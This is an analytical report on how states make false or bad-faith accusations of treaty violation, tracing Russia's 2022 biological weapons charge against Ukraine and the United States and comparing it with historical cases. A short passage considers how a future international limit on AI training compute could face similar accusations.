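# False accusations of treaty violation as a weapon against arms control, and how a limit on AI computing power could withstand them

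## What a compliance accusation is and how it can be made in bad faith

In March 2022, a week and a half after it invaded Ukraine, Russia accused the United States of funding a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Such a programme would breach the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons. Russia took the accusation to the treaty's members and to the UN Security Council but persuaded neither. In October 2026, the Russian foreign ministry official Konstantin Vorontsov repeated it before the General Assembly's disarmament committee, according to Life.ru's *МИД России потребовал от США объяснить деятельность биолабораторий на Украине* (2026).

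A compliance accusation is a claim by one state that another has broken a treaty to which both belong. Arms control needs such claims because no treaty has a police force. A member that suspects cheating has to raise the matter itself, and many treaties set out procedures for doing so. A government that suspects no cheating can use the same procedures to damage a rival or the treaty.

### Where a state can lodge a charge

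The quietest way to raise a compliance concern is for one government to ask another about it. Article V of the BWC obliges members to consult, bilaterally or multilaterally, over any problem in applying the treaty, and a government that only wants to know what a building is for need not go further. Vorontsov's statement of October 2026 had the outward form of such a question, but he made it in public. He said Moscow expected proper answers from the United States as a depositary of the treaty (one of the states that keep its official text), according to Главком's *Росія висунула США вимогу щодо біологічних досліджень в Україні*, a Ukrainian news report.

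Article V also lets a member call a formal consultative meeting of all members. Two countries have done so, Cuba in 1997 and Russia in 2022, according to *Diplomacy disrupted* (Sundelson, Gronvall and colleagues, 2025), a study of how the Russian charge affected the treaty's meetings. The members can hear both sides there, but they have no inspectors to send afterwards.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a standing organisation that a member can ask to inspect a site in another member's territory. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, the only step beyond a meeting of members is Article VI, which allows a member to ask the UN Security Council to investigate a breach. Russia made the first Article VI complaint in October 2022. Each of the Council's five permanent members, including Russia and the United States, can veto an investigation. A complaint by one permanent member against another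 therefore has almost no chance of leading to an investigation, and both sides know this when the complaint is made.

A government can also bypass the treaty's procedures and make its accusation to the public. In 2022, Russia began with a message on Twitter and a series of press briefings, and used the treaty's procedures only months later.

### True or false, believed or not

Two questions sort these accusations. Did the violation happen? And does the accuser believe that it did?

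| | The accuser believes the charge | The accuser knows it is false or does not care |
|---|---|---|
| **The violation happened** | A correct charge | An invented charge that happens to be right |
| **The violation did not happen** | An honest mistake | An invented charge that is false |

In this report, a "manufactured accusation" is one that falls in the right-hand column, meaning a charge of treaty violation by a state that knows it to be false or does not care whether it is true. Soviet governments made well-known biological weapons charges that were both invented and false. Sundelson and colleagues recall that in the 1950s the Soviet Union, with North Korea and China, falsely accused the United States of using biological weapons in the Korean War, and that in the 1980s the KGB and the East German security ministry used news outlets to spread the story that Pentagon experiments had caused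 the AIDS pandemic.

A government can also make a false accusation honestly. Suppose its satellites photograph a new high-security laboratory beside a neighbour's army base, and a defector describes weapons work inside. The government accuses the neighbour of violating the treaty. If the laboratory makes vaccines for soldiers and the defector lied to get a visa, the accusation is false, but the government made it in good faith. Treating every failed accusation as a lie will discourage honest governments from voicing their suspicions, and members of a treaty without inspectors have few other ways to learn about cheating.

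The top right cell matters in practice because a government can forge a document about a secret programme that really exists. Exposing the forgery then discredits the accuser but doesn't settle whether the accused is guilty.

A government that puts the chance of a violation at one in five does not, in the ordinary sense, "believe" that one occurred, but it has good reason to ask, and Article V exists for exactly that. The test should be whether the government has a real suspicion and presents it as no stronger than it is. Officials within a government may also believe different things. The officers who assemble a dossier may know that it is worthless while the ambassador who reads it out thinks it is true. When judging the state, the knowledge of those who built the charge and decided to use it should count for more than the speaker's sincerity.

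A state acts in bad faith when it makes a charge for some purpose other than finding out whether a violation occurred. Every manufactured accusation meets that definition, since a government that does not care about the answer is not trying to learn it. But a state can also act in bad faith when its charge is true and it believes the charge. For example, a government may withhold solid evidence of a real violation for two years, then publish it in the week of a summit that it wants to wreck. The accused state must still respond to the evidence, and pointing at the accuser's motives does not do that. Motives are usually mixed, and even an honest accuser may enjoy a rival's embarrassment. A fair test is whether the accuser would accept a good answer, which others have to infer from its conduct and its documents.

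Sundelson and colleagues are firm that the 2022 charge was false. The Ukrainian laboratories exist, but they do peaceful work such as tracking epidemics and developing diagnostics. They also point out that Russia knew the American programme well, having received money from it for many years. This is evidence of bad faith, but not proof, because Russia could have suspected that the programme had changed since it left.

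### Why arms control treaties are exposed

The first problem is that the same facility can serve a permitted purpose or a forbidden one. A laboratory that develops a vaccine needs the live pathogen, the means to grow it and sometimes animals to infect, and a weapons laboratory needs much the same. So the BWC's ban depends largely on the purpose of the work, which a photograph can't show.

American funding in Ukraine illustrates this. In the 1990s the United States began the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme to secure weapons, materials and laboratories in the former Soviet states and to keep weapons scientists from selling their skills abroad. The US Department of Defense signed an agreement with Ukraine's health ministry in 2005 to stop dangerous pathogens and expertise from spreading, and 46 Ukrainian facilities have since received money or technical help. So the Pentagon did pay for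 work in laboratories that held dangerous pathogens. Article X of the BWC asks members to share equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology, while Article III forbids them to help anyone acquire biological weapons. Whether a grant to a foreign laboratory honours Article X or breaks Article III depends entirely on what the laboratory does with it, so an accuser can get every other fact right and misrepresent only the purpose.

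Secrecy makes bad-faith accusations easier. Governments have legitimate reasons to keep details of their laboratories secret, because a public list of which building holds which pathogen would help a thief, and work on protecting soldiers reveals where they are vulnerable. An outsider cannot easily tell this secrecy from an attempt to hide a violation. Openness is also a weaker defence than one might expect. Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, found that many of the papers Russia presented as classified documents from captured laboratories had been on public websites for years, including that of the US embassy in Kyiv.

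It is also hard to prove that something does not exist. A single weapons laboratory would prove the accusation, whereas disproving it requires checking every place the work could be hidden. Each clean inspection therefore reassures observers only a little. As a hypothetical example, suppose that an observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that exactly one of the 46 facilities hides weapons work, with each equally likely to be the one. Inspectors who never miss anything visit ten of them and find nothing. If the hidden work exists, there was still a 78 per cent chance (36 in 46) that it was in a facility they did not visit, so the observer's estimate should fall only from 10 per cent to about 8. Visiting all 46 would bring it to zero, but the accuser could then allege that the work is hidden in a forty-seventh.

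An accuser can also frame a charge so that a lack of evidence seems to support it. In its message of 6 March 2022, Russia claimed to have found evidence of an emergency clean-up to remove traces of the alleged programme. If that claim were accepted, an empty laboratory would be consistent with guilt. Zanders adds that Russia kept raising new allegations, so that Ukraine and the United States could never adequately answer the whole charge.

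### What the Biological Weapons Convention can and cannot check

The BWC was the first treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons. Its members promise never, in any circumstances, to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep biological weapons, and to destroy any they have or turn them to peaceful use. It has been in force since 1975 and had 189 members in September 2025, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

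The treaty has no verification system, meaning agreed ways for members to check one another's compliance, such as declarations, monitoring and inspections. It also has no organisation to carry out verification. Its Implementation Support Unit, a Geneva office for which the members approved four staff, runs meetings and circulates paperwork. Negotiations on a binding protocol to strengthen the treaty began in the 1990s and stopped in 2001. A working group of members took up verification again in 2023. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that the group still had no agreed report by the end of August 2026 and had one five-day session left, in December, before the 2027 review conference. At review conferences, normally held five years apart, all members review the treaty and take decisions by consensus.

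In place of verification, the members exchange annual reports, which they call confidence-building measures. They created this system at the 1986 review conference. By 15 April each year, a government is supposed to describe its research centres and laboratories, its biological defence programme, unusual outbreaks of disease, relevant laws, any past weapons programme and its vaccine plants. Later review conferences have urged members to file, but nothing happens to a member that does not. Members filed a record 113 reports in 2024. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 members had filed for that year, and the Support Unit expected a new record.

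These figures are an improvement, since the number of members that had never filed a report fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 by August 2025. But the reports still do little to protect a state from an accusation, because the accused state writes them itself and nobody checks them. The head of the Support Unit told members in August 2025 that they are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). About 65 per cent of that year's reports were open only to other members, who seldom read them. In a poll of some 60 national officials at a workshop in late 2024, 59 per cent said they never or hardly ever read other countries' reports, and 7 per cent said they did so regularly. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence building measures*, likewise find that low participation,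 doubts about accuracy, little analysis and restricted access have held the system back.

### What an accuser can gain

A state can use an accusation as a pretext. The American representative at the 2022 consultative meeting said that Russia was using the procedure "to falsely justify its war of aggression against Ukraine". He spoke for the accused party, but the timing is consistent with his claim. Zanders considers the precise motives for the longer campaign against American-funded laboratories in the former Soviet states uncertain, but suggests that they may partly lie in President Putin's wish to regain control over former Soviet territory.

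An accusation can also help hide the accuser's own violations, because a violator stands out less when everyone is under suspicion. The Soviet Union built up a large biological arsenal during the Cold War, while it was also accusing the United States. The timing does not prove that the Soviet Union made its accusations to hide the arsenal, though that effect would have been useful to it.

An accusation can easily delay and divide a body that works by consensus. At the review conference in late 2022, the Russian charge took up more than three hours of discussion, and members left without an agreed review of how the treaty was working. Sundelson and colleagues write that if other delegations accepted Russia's proposals, they would lend the charge some legitimacy, but if they refused, they would put agreement on everything else at risk.

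An accuser can also attack a treaty's inspectors. If they find no violation, it can call them incompetent or corrupt, and people will put less trust in their next honest finding. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors, so accusations create distrust of the laboratories and the foreign programmes that support them. A host government may decide that American help with disease surveillance is not worth the trouble.

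Some of these gains depend more on persuasion than others. A pretext has to convince somebody, if only the accuser's own public. An accusation can cause delay even when no other delegation believes it, which partly explains why a government might keep up a charge that has already failed.

### Compute and a compute regime

States could face the same problem over artificial intelligence. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems, counted in operations or in specialised chips. A compute regime would be an international agreement that limits the compute used to train AI systems, together with the means of verifying it. None is in force. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how states might check rules on large-scale compute, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared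 uses follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, in known data centres or hidden ones. Many of the technical means for this do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. A compute regime would share the conditions that expose the BWC to bad-faith accusations. The same chips can train a permitted system or a forbidden one, developers guard their models and code closely, and a state accused of running a secret data centre would have to show that there is none.

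## Tracing how a charge was put together

To trace a charge, an analyst follows each claim back to its earliest known source and checks how much of the claim that source supports. Much of the material in Russia's charge about the Ukrainian laboratories had been published long before the invasion, and the method of spreading it dates back at least to the Cold War.

### The AIDS story of the 1980s

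In July 1983 *Patriot*, an Indian newspaper, published an article claiming that AIDS came from research at Fort Detrick, an American army laboratory in Maryland. The article also said the work would soon move to Pakistan, which would alarm Indian readers in particular. The KGB was most likely behind it. According to East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023), the article failed to stir up the anti-American feeling its planners wanted, and two years passed before the next attempt.

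On 7 September 1985 the KGB wrote to the Bulgarian intelligence service about a new series of "measures". History News Network's *Lessons From Operation 'Denver,' the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign* quotes their stated goal, which was to persuade people abroad that AIDS came from secret American experiments with biological weapons "that have spun out of control". On 30 October the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* repeated the Fort Detrick claim and cited the *Patriot* article as support, according to East Carolina University. An Indian newspaper and a Soviet one now seemed to support each other, though the KGB was probably the source of both.

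Soviet-bloc intelligence services and the Novosti press agency then spread the story abroad. It found an audience in Africa, where many people resented Western claims that the disease had started on their continent. The KGB and the Stasi, the East German security ministry, also publicized Jakob Segal, an East German biologist with his own theory of the disease. The Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”* leaves open whether, or how far, the Stasi influenced him, and he may simply have believed what he wrote. In a memo quoted on spid.center, the KGB noted that Britain's *Sunday Express* had taken up the story "without our pushing". According to *Disinformation Campaigns in Russia*, by the consultancy Grey Dynamics, Yevgeny Primakov, then head of Russian foreign intelligence, admitted in 1992 that the KGB had been behind the Soviet articles.

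The letter of September 1985 is unusually good evidence of bad faith, because the accuser used it to tell an ally its purpose. Zanders had no such letter when he reconstructed the Ukrainian charge. He argues that Russia followed scripts from the Soviet era, and the resemblance is close, but an honest suspicion can also move from a newspaper to a foreign ministry. An investigator therefore has to examine the content of the charge as well as its route.

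### The American programme and the laboratory in Georgia

Russia once took part in the kind of work it later denounced. In 1994 it joined the United States, the European Union and Japan in setting up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. A parallel centre in Kyiv served Ukraine, Georgia and other former Soviet states. The Pentagon's threat reduction programme had started in 1991, mainly with nuclear weapons, and soon extended to biological laboratories. By the end of the 2000s, according to Zanders, Russia had come to see such work in neighbouring countries as incompatible with its security. In August 2010 President Medvedev announced that Russia would leave the Moscow centre.

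The official title of the 2005 agreement between the Pentagon and Ukraine's health ministry ends with the words "Development of Biological Weapons" because the agreement was meant to prevent it. The State Department published the agreement in its treaty series. Part of what Russia's ambassador to the UN, Vasily Nebenzia, told the Security Council in 2022 was true: the Pentagon supported joint research on dangerous pathogens in Ukraine under this agreement.

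Zanders finds that the campaign against Ukraine seems to have begun only after a similar one against Georgia. If the agreement itself had alarmed Moscow, one would expect public complaints soon after 2005. Tensions in Georgia had been rising since early 2008, and Russia invaded later that year. In 2011 an American-funded public health laboratory opened outside Tbilisi, later named after Richard Lugar, one of the main sponsors of the threat reduction programme. In March 2011 a blogger was already writing about "bio weapons" and "secret ops" there. In April 2012 the head of Rospotrebnadzor, Russia's consumer health agency, accused Georgia of sabotaging Russia with swine fever. Allegations against the laboratory have continued, even after Georgia opened it to foreign experts in 2018.

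### From web articles to joint statements

One of the earliest articles about Ukraine that Zanders found appeared online in October 2013. Its author attacked the building of a high-security laboratory near Merefa, outside Kharkiv, and claimed that the Pentagon was using a worldwide network to move national pathogen collections to the United States for a weapons programme. He also listed similar laboratories in other former Soviet states, which made them seem to encircle Russia. A second writer took up the encirclement theme in November 2014 and traced the American collaboration to the Orange Revolution of 2004, in which Ukraine's pro-Russian candidate lost the presidency.

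The Bulgarian blogger Dilyana Gaytandzhieva, who had written at length about the Lugar laboratory, added documents to the charge. Her articles on Ukraine often included copies of papers that Russia later used in its own case. One of these articles appeared on 24 January 2022, a month before the invasion. Zanders thinks some of her documents may have come from an anti-plague station in Simferopol, in Crimea, which Russia had held since 2014. An analyst should treat a paper that appears on a blog, in a ministry briefing and in a UN document as one piece of evidence.

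Diplomats were meanwhile making a similar case. In October 2021 the Russian and Chinese foreign ministers expressed "serious concerns" about more than 200 American laboratories abroad. Lentzos and Francese, in *Biological Weapons Convention*, point out that the ministers combined this complaint with a call for a verification protocol, which many countries wanted anyway. Presidents Putin and Xi did the same on 4 February 2022, twenty days before the invasion. The United States had already put three Russian defence ministry sites on an export control list in 2020 for links to biological weapons, and in April 2021 it had stated for the first time that Russia had an offensive programme. Part of the Russian campaign may therefore have been retaliation, which would explain its timing but would not make its claims any truer.

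### What Russia alleged in March 2022

The hashtag #USBiolabs began trending on Twitter on 24 February, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, according to the timeline in *Allegations against the US and Ukraine* (2022). Ten days later the Russian defence ministry announced that its forces had found evidence of a weapons programme. On 10 March it claimed that American-backed research in Ukraine and Georgia was meant to create "bio-agents capable of selectively targeting different ethnic populations", according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine Briefing* (2022).

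Nebenzia took the case to the Security Council the next day. Zanders's chronology puts this first meeting on 13 March, a Sunday, but the UN's records point to the 11th. *High Representative's briefing to the Security Council*, by the UN's disarmament chief, Nakamitsu (2022), is dated 11 March, and Nebenzia gave the same date at the second meeting, on 18 March.

Nebenzia said that Ukraine had at least 30 laboratories where scientists used synthetic biology to make plague, anthrax, cholera and other diseases more dangerous. He said the Pentagon paid for and supervised the work because it did not want to expose Americans to the risks, while Ukrainian staff had a subordinate role and did not know the true purpose. He also said that both governments had left the projects out of their annual reports to treaty members, and that the laboratories destroyed the evidence when Russian troops approached.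 In the UN Security Council's verbatim record of 18 March, *Threats to international peace and security* (2022), he added that the United States had blocked a verification system for almost 20 years.

Izumi Nakamitsu told the Council at both meetings that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine. She said on 18 March that the UN had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate, so her statement was not a finding that Ukraine was innocent. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said that Ukraine had public health laboratories, which the United States helped to run safely, and no weapons laboratories.

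China gave Russia limited support. Its representative said on 11 March that Russia's concerns deserved an adequate answer, with "comprehensive clarification and verification", according to the United Nations summary of the meeting. Nebenzia later backed a Chinese demand for data on 360 American-controlled laboratories around the world. But China did not itself allege in the Council that Ukraine or the United States had broken the treaty.

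### The documents and the destroyed samples

Much of what Russia circulated as classified documents was already public. Zanders traces the contents to the websites of the US embassy and the science centre in Kyiv, open hearings in Congress and published scientific papers. Ukraine had described its disease surveillance to treaty members in four papers as early as July 2004. The United States has also reported regularly to them on its foreign projects under Article X, the provision on peaceful cooperation.

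On 18 March Nebenzia answered doubts about the documents by pointing to genuine signatures of American officials and inviting journalists to check one with the official who had signed. But a genuine signature shows only that an official approved a project, not that the project was for weapons.

The file eventually grew to more than 300 pages. Zanders observes that disinformation about biology often relies on long, apparently detailed articles with many links, which give readers the impression that someone has checked the claims. A long dossier can have the same effect. It also takes far more work to answer than to assemble, and anyone who rebuts ten pages still seems to have left the rest unanswered.

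The charge of a cover-up also started from a real event, because Ukrainian laboratories destroyed pathogens after the invasion began. Igor Konashenkov, the Russian defence ministry's spokesman, said that the United States had ordered this. According to Zanders, the scientists were following advice from the World Health Organization, which feared that shelling, or soldiers untrained in handling samples, might release something dangerous. A laboratory with only diagnostic samples would have had good reason to follow that advice, so the destruction is not evidence of weapons.

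Nebenzia also alleged that staff at a laboratory in Kherson had destroyed papers, which the WHO's advice does not explain. He said they wanted to hide an outbreak of dirofilariasis, a worm infection that mosquitoes carry, from Russian experts. By his account, the outbreak consisted of four cases in February 2019, and American officials visited local health facilities that April and copied medical records. If this is accurate, a visit two months after an unusual cluster of cases is what one would expect from people studying it. Staff may also burn files to protect patients and colleagues when an invading army is about to take their town.

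### Following the claims back to their sources

Russian officials described the research on wild birds in three ways within nine days. On 10 March Konashenkov said that the United States had planned work in Ukraine on "pathogens of birds, bats and reptiles". On 11 March Nebenzia spoke of a programme to study the possibility of spreading infections, including the H5N1 strain of bird flu, through migratory birds. On 18 March he gave the project's name, Flu Fly Away, and its host, the Institute of Veterinary Medicine in Kharkiv. He said that the institute had studied wild birds as carriers of avian flu, assessed when the disease might spread out of control, damage the economy and threaten food safety, and collected strains that might cause epidemics or jump between species.

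The fullest description of the project is also the most innocent, because a veterinary institute that wants to protect poultry farms has to know how wild birds carry flu and which strains could infect other animals or people. The phrase "spreading infections using birds" presents what the institute was studying as its goal. To support the charge, Russia would have needed evidence of work that has no place in disease control, such as making a strain more contagious, growing it in bulk or building a way to release it. Nebenzia mentioned no such work when he described the project on 18 March. He could still have asked how safely the institute stored its strains, but that question would have been about accidents rather than weapons.

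On 18 March Nebenzia distributed a second document, which gave Russia a better argument. It was a plan for $32 million of American technical assistance to four laboratories, in Kyiv, Odesa, Lviv and Kharkiv, that belonged to Ukraine's defence ministry rather than its health ministry. By his account, the Pentagon set the tasks and listed the equipment, its contractor Black & Veatch paid no Ukrainian tax, and the Ukrainians had to give American staff timely access. He concluded that Ukraine had given the Pentagon "carte blanche" to conduct dangerous experiments.

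American officials had stressed help for public health, so the aid to military laboratories needed explaining. But the four laboratories were regional health and epidemiology departments, and the treaty allows an army to study diseases to protect its soldiers. A donor who pays for equipment normally wants access to see how it is used, and tax exemptions are common in foreign aid. Nebenzia had evidence of military laboratories and of biological research, but by calling the combination a "military biological programme", he implied a purpose for which the plan, as he described it, offered no evidence.

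Nebenzia also found the choice of diseases suspicious. In a project called UP-8, the four laboratories had studied Crimean-Congo fever, leptospirosis and hantavirus, which occur naturally in both Ukraine and Russia. He suggested that the Americans were interested in these diseases because an attack could pass for a natural outbreak. But a country's health service most needs to study the diseases that occur naturally there. At the treaty members' meeting in September 2022, Russia objected that the collections in Ukrainian laboratories had little relevance to the main diseases found in Ukraine. If both arguments were accepted, a Ukrainian laboratory could hold hardly any pathogen without suspicion.

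Russia needed a longer chain of inference to base a charge on a US patent for a drone that would release mosquitoes. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, lists the patent among Russia's four main points at that meeting. Russia claimed that the invention could be used in biological warfare. An inventor can obtain a US patent without building the device, so even if the drone could be used that way, the patent does not show that one exists. Russia would also have had to show that the American government wanted such a drone and that Ukrainian laboratories were involved.

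Several of Nebenzia's other claims in March had the same weakness:

| What Nebenzia reported | What he inferred | What the inference lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A Kharkiv laboratory studied how bats pass diseases to people, in work with the Lugar laboratory | The pathogens found in such projects were among the most attractive for use as weapons | Any sign that someone turned them into weapons |
| Laboratories sent blood serum from Ukrainians abroad | The research might serve weapons aimed at ethnic groups | A description of any such weapon; laboratories routinely test serum for signs of past infection |
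| A drug-resistant strain of tuberculosis caused more than 70 cases near Peski, in eastern Ukraine, in 2018 | The outbreak "does not appear to be an accident" | A link between the strain and any laboratory |
| The United States and Ukraine omitted projects from their annual reports to treaty members | They were hiding a military programme | An explanation of why the United States described its foreign projects in other reports to the same members |

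These gaps show that Russia's evidence, even where it was accurate, did not establish the charge, though they do not prove that the Ukrainian laboratories were innocent.

### From the Security Council to the treaty

Russia kept adding material through the spring. It sent its documents to all treaty members on 16 March, raised the charge at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 31 March and held an informal meeting of Security Council members on 6 April. On 13 May the Council met on the subject for the third time. In *Statement by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia at UN Security Council briefing*, Nebenzia (2022) referred to projects with "characteristic features of a secret military biological program" and used the alleged danger to justify the invasion. A UN official told the Council that the UN was still unaware of any such programme.

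Zanders found that Russia appears not to have consulted the United States or Ukraine directly during these months. *Allegations against the US and Ukraine* calls this a reversal of the usual order, since states normally use Article V to consult each other before they turn to the Security Council. On 13 June Russia finally sent Washington a note listing its questions and requesting a reply within ten days. Lentzos and Francese write that Russia also approached Kyiv, though Zanders notes that Ukraine mentioned no consultations in its opening statement that September.

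The United States replied on 23 June. It complained that the note contained no "actual questions" and that the attached documents were "unreadable or virtually unreadable". It asked for legible copies and promised an answer within 30 days of receiving them. Russia rejected the request five days later. On 29 June, sixteen days after its first note, it called for a formal consultative meeting of all treaty members.

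## Telling an invented charge from a mistaken or a true one

Russia's delay in questioning Washington and its refusal to send legible documents look damning, but honest accusers can also be impatient or secretive. An assessor needs to know how well such warning signs work in cases where more has come out about what the accuser believed. Six questions cover most of them:

- Access: does the accuser answer questions about its evidence and accept an outside inquiry?
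- Change: when the accused replies, does the accuser deal with the reply or switch to something new?
- Verdict: did the accuser announce its conclusion before the accused could respond?
- Refutation: would the accuser accept any finding as clearing the accused?
- Independence: does any of the evidence come from someone other than the accuser?
- Timing: does the charge help the accuser towards some other aim?

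Independence helps mainly in judging whether the charge is true, and the other five signs in judging whether the accuser is sincere. Each sign is useful only to the extent that honest and dishonest accusers differ in how often they show it.

### Germ warfare in Korea

North Korea first accused the United States of using biological weapons on 8 May 1951, in a cable to the president of the UN Security Council, as Leitenberg recounts in *False Allegations of U.S. Biological Weapons Use during the Korean War* (2019). Early in 1952 North Korea, China and the Soviet Union began a much larger campaign. They alleged attacks on people, animals and crops with bacteria, viruses and disease-carrying insects, according to Leitenberg's 1998 article *New Russian Evidence on the Korean War Biological Warfare Allegations*.

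*China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons*, a 2016 working paper by Leitenberg, describes how Soviet propaganda prepared the way for China's allegations. In 1949 and 1950 it accused the United States of testing plague on the Inuit of Alaska, and Chinese broadcasts claimed that the Americans were working with Shiro Ishii, a leading figure in Japan's wartime biological weapons programme. The claim about Ishii had a real basis, because American officials had spared him prosecution in return for his data.

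The United States denied the charge and in March 1952 asked the International Committee of the Red Cross to investigate. The Committee offered to send a team, but China and North Korea never accepted, and in July the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for a Red Cross inquiry. The accusers instead invited visitors they had chosen themselves. The best known, a commission of scientists led by the British biochemist Joseph Needham, endorsed the charge in a long report but relied heavily on specimens and witnesses that its hosts supplied. Captured American airmen also confessed to dropping germ bombs. They withdrew their confessions after their release, though by then they risked prosecution at home if they didn't.

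No large epidemic followed the alleged attacks, and the Chinese authorities credited their own hygiene campaign for this. An epidemic would have been taken as proof of an attack, so neither outcome would have counted against the charge.

An assessor in 1952 would have had reason to suspect that the charges were invented, and twelve Soviet documents that surfaced in 1998 strengthen that suspicion. In several of them, written in the weeks after Stalin's death in 1953, Soviet advisers told security chief Lavrenty Beria how they had helped North Korea create false sites of infection to show foreign delegations. In May 1953 Moscow told Mao that the charges were fictitious. Leitenberg calls them "contrived and fraudulent".

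The documents' provenance is weak. Someone copied them by hand in the Russian Presidential Archive, and the Japanese newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* obtained the copies. The editor who published them in English, with separate commentaries by the historian Kathryn Weathersby and by Leitenberg, warned that nobody had checked them against the originals. Stephen Endicott and Edward Hagerman, two historians who argue that the United States did use germ weapons, object in *Twelve Newly Released Soviet-era 'Documents'* that the source is undisclosed and that the papers lack the volume numbers other scholars would need to find them. In a later comment on Leitenberg's article, they add that he had softened his conclusions and now left some questions open. The dispute continues, and Powell, who reviewed the literature on both sides, describes that literature as extensive.

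Beria also had a motive for collecting such statements, since they damaged a rival. But a separate Chinese source supports them. Wu Zhili, who headed the medical service of the Chinese forces in Korea, wrote in a 1997 memoir that the germ war had been a false alarm and that his investigators had found no evidence of it. Endicott and Hagerman's objections to the Soviet papers do not apply to his account. Together, the Soviet papers and the memoir make it very likely that the charge was false and that officials on the accusing side knew it.

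Wu's memoir also suggests how the charge could have begun honestly. Soldiers who found insects on the snow may have believed that aircraft had dropped them. Mao told the Soviet ambassador in 1953 that the campaign had started from reports by commanders at the front. If so, the charge became an invention when leaders kept making it after their own doctors had found nothing to support it. An assessor therefore has to ask what the accuser believed at each stage, including long after the first accusation. China and North Korea had kept up the charge for 67 years, by Leitenberg's count.

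### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, announced that the United States had physical evidence of toxin weapons in Southeast Asia. Refugees from Laos, many of them Hmong, had said that aircraft released a yellow substance and that people then fell ill and died. A laboratory had found trichothecenes, poisons that certain fungi make, on plant material from Cambodia. The United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying such toxins to its allies in the region, which would have breached the Biological Weapons Convention.

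When scientists put samples of the yellow spots under a microscope, they found pollen. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, Thomas Seeley, a honeybee specialist, and several colleagues argued that the spots were the droppings of wild Asian honeybees, which leave the nest in large numbers and defecate in flight. The pollen grains had lost their protein, as they do in a bee's gut. In 1984 Meselson and Seeley went to Thailand and saw bees produce showers of yellow spots. Chinese scientists had explained a yellow rain in Jiangsu province the same way in the 1970s. American military laboratories meanwhile tested many more samples and could not confirm the toxins.

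American officials had first explained the pollen as an ingredient that the weapon's makers had added to help deliver the poison. This turned a finding that should have weakened the charge into part of it, as one would expect if the charge were invented. Haig had also announced his conclusion on very little physical evidence, and the charge suited an administration that wanted money from Congress for new chemical weapons. Anyone who only counted warning signs might have concluded that the charge was invented.

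The charge was more probably a mistake. The officials had refugees' accounts and a positive laboratory result, and they supported a UN investigation. The UN's experts could not enter Laos or Cambodia and reached no firm conclusion. Cuba may have made a similar mistake in 1997, when it accused the United States of dropping a crop pest from an aircraft.

The United States has never withdrawn the charge, and some scholars think it was right to make it. The bees explain the yellow spots but not the deaths that refugees described. Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer argued in 2007 that the evidence as a whole supported some kind of chemical attack. If they are right, Haig's officials misread the physical traces of a real attack.

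### Iraq in 2003

Iraq had made chemical and biological weapons before 1991 and had concealed the biological programme from UN inspectors until 1995, so it was reasonable to suspect that it was hiding weapons again. UN inspectors returned in November 2002. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for producing germs, stocks of chemical weapons and a renewed nuclear programme.

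The inspectors followed up many American leads. They found missiles that flew farther than the UN allowed, but none of the stocks Powell had described. On 7 March the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks in 1991 and had no active programme to make biological or nuclear weapons.

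Official inquiries divided the blame differently. A presidential commission found in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" about almost everything, but found no sign that politicians had made analysts change their conclusions. In 2008, the majority on the Senate intelligence committee concluded that politicians had repeatedly presented doubtful intelligence as fact. A leaked British memo of July 2002 recorded an intelligence chief's impression that in Washington "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy".

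Senior American officials probably thought that Iraq had some forbidden weapons, as did several governments that opposed the war. But someone who sincerely expects to find weapons can still act in bad faith by using the charge to justify a decision already made. The inspectors were then the best means of finding out whether Iraq had the weapons, and the invasion ended their work. The administration's defenders answer that Iraq had deceived inspectors before, so a few more months of clean inspections would have proved little.

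A charge made in bad faith is not necessarily a manufactured one. That label may fit some parts of Powell's case better than others, because a single speech can contain sincere claims, exaggerated ones and some that nobody tried hard to check. The claim about mobile laboratories came largely from an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had lied. He deceived the American officials who passed on his story, but those who had heard doubts about him and kept quiet were at least careless with the truth.

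### The missile treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. For three years Washington did not publicly name the weapon, the 9M729, and Russia complained that it could not answer such a vague charge. American officials replied that they had privately given Moscow details of the tests.

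Russia at first denied that any such missile existed. After the Americans published its name, Russia acknowledged the missile but said its range was below 500 kilometres. NATO governments endorsed the American charge in December 2018, and the Dutch government said its own information confirmed it. The charge was probably true, although outsiders cannot check the range because the flight data remain secret.

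In January 2019 Russia invited foreign military attachés to see what it said was the missile's canister and launcher. The United States and several allies stayed away. The visit could not have settled the dispute, because nobody can measure a missile's range by looking at a closed canister. It would therefore be crude to answer the access question by saying that the accuser refused to look at the evidence.

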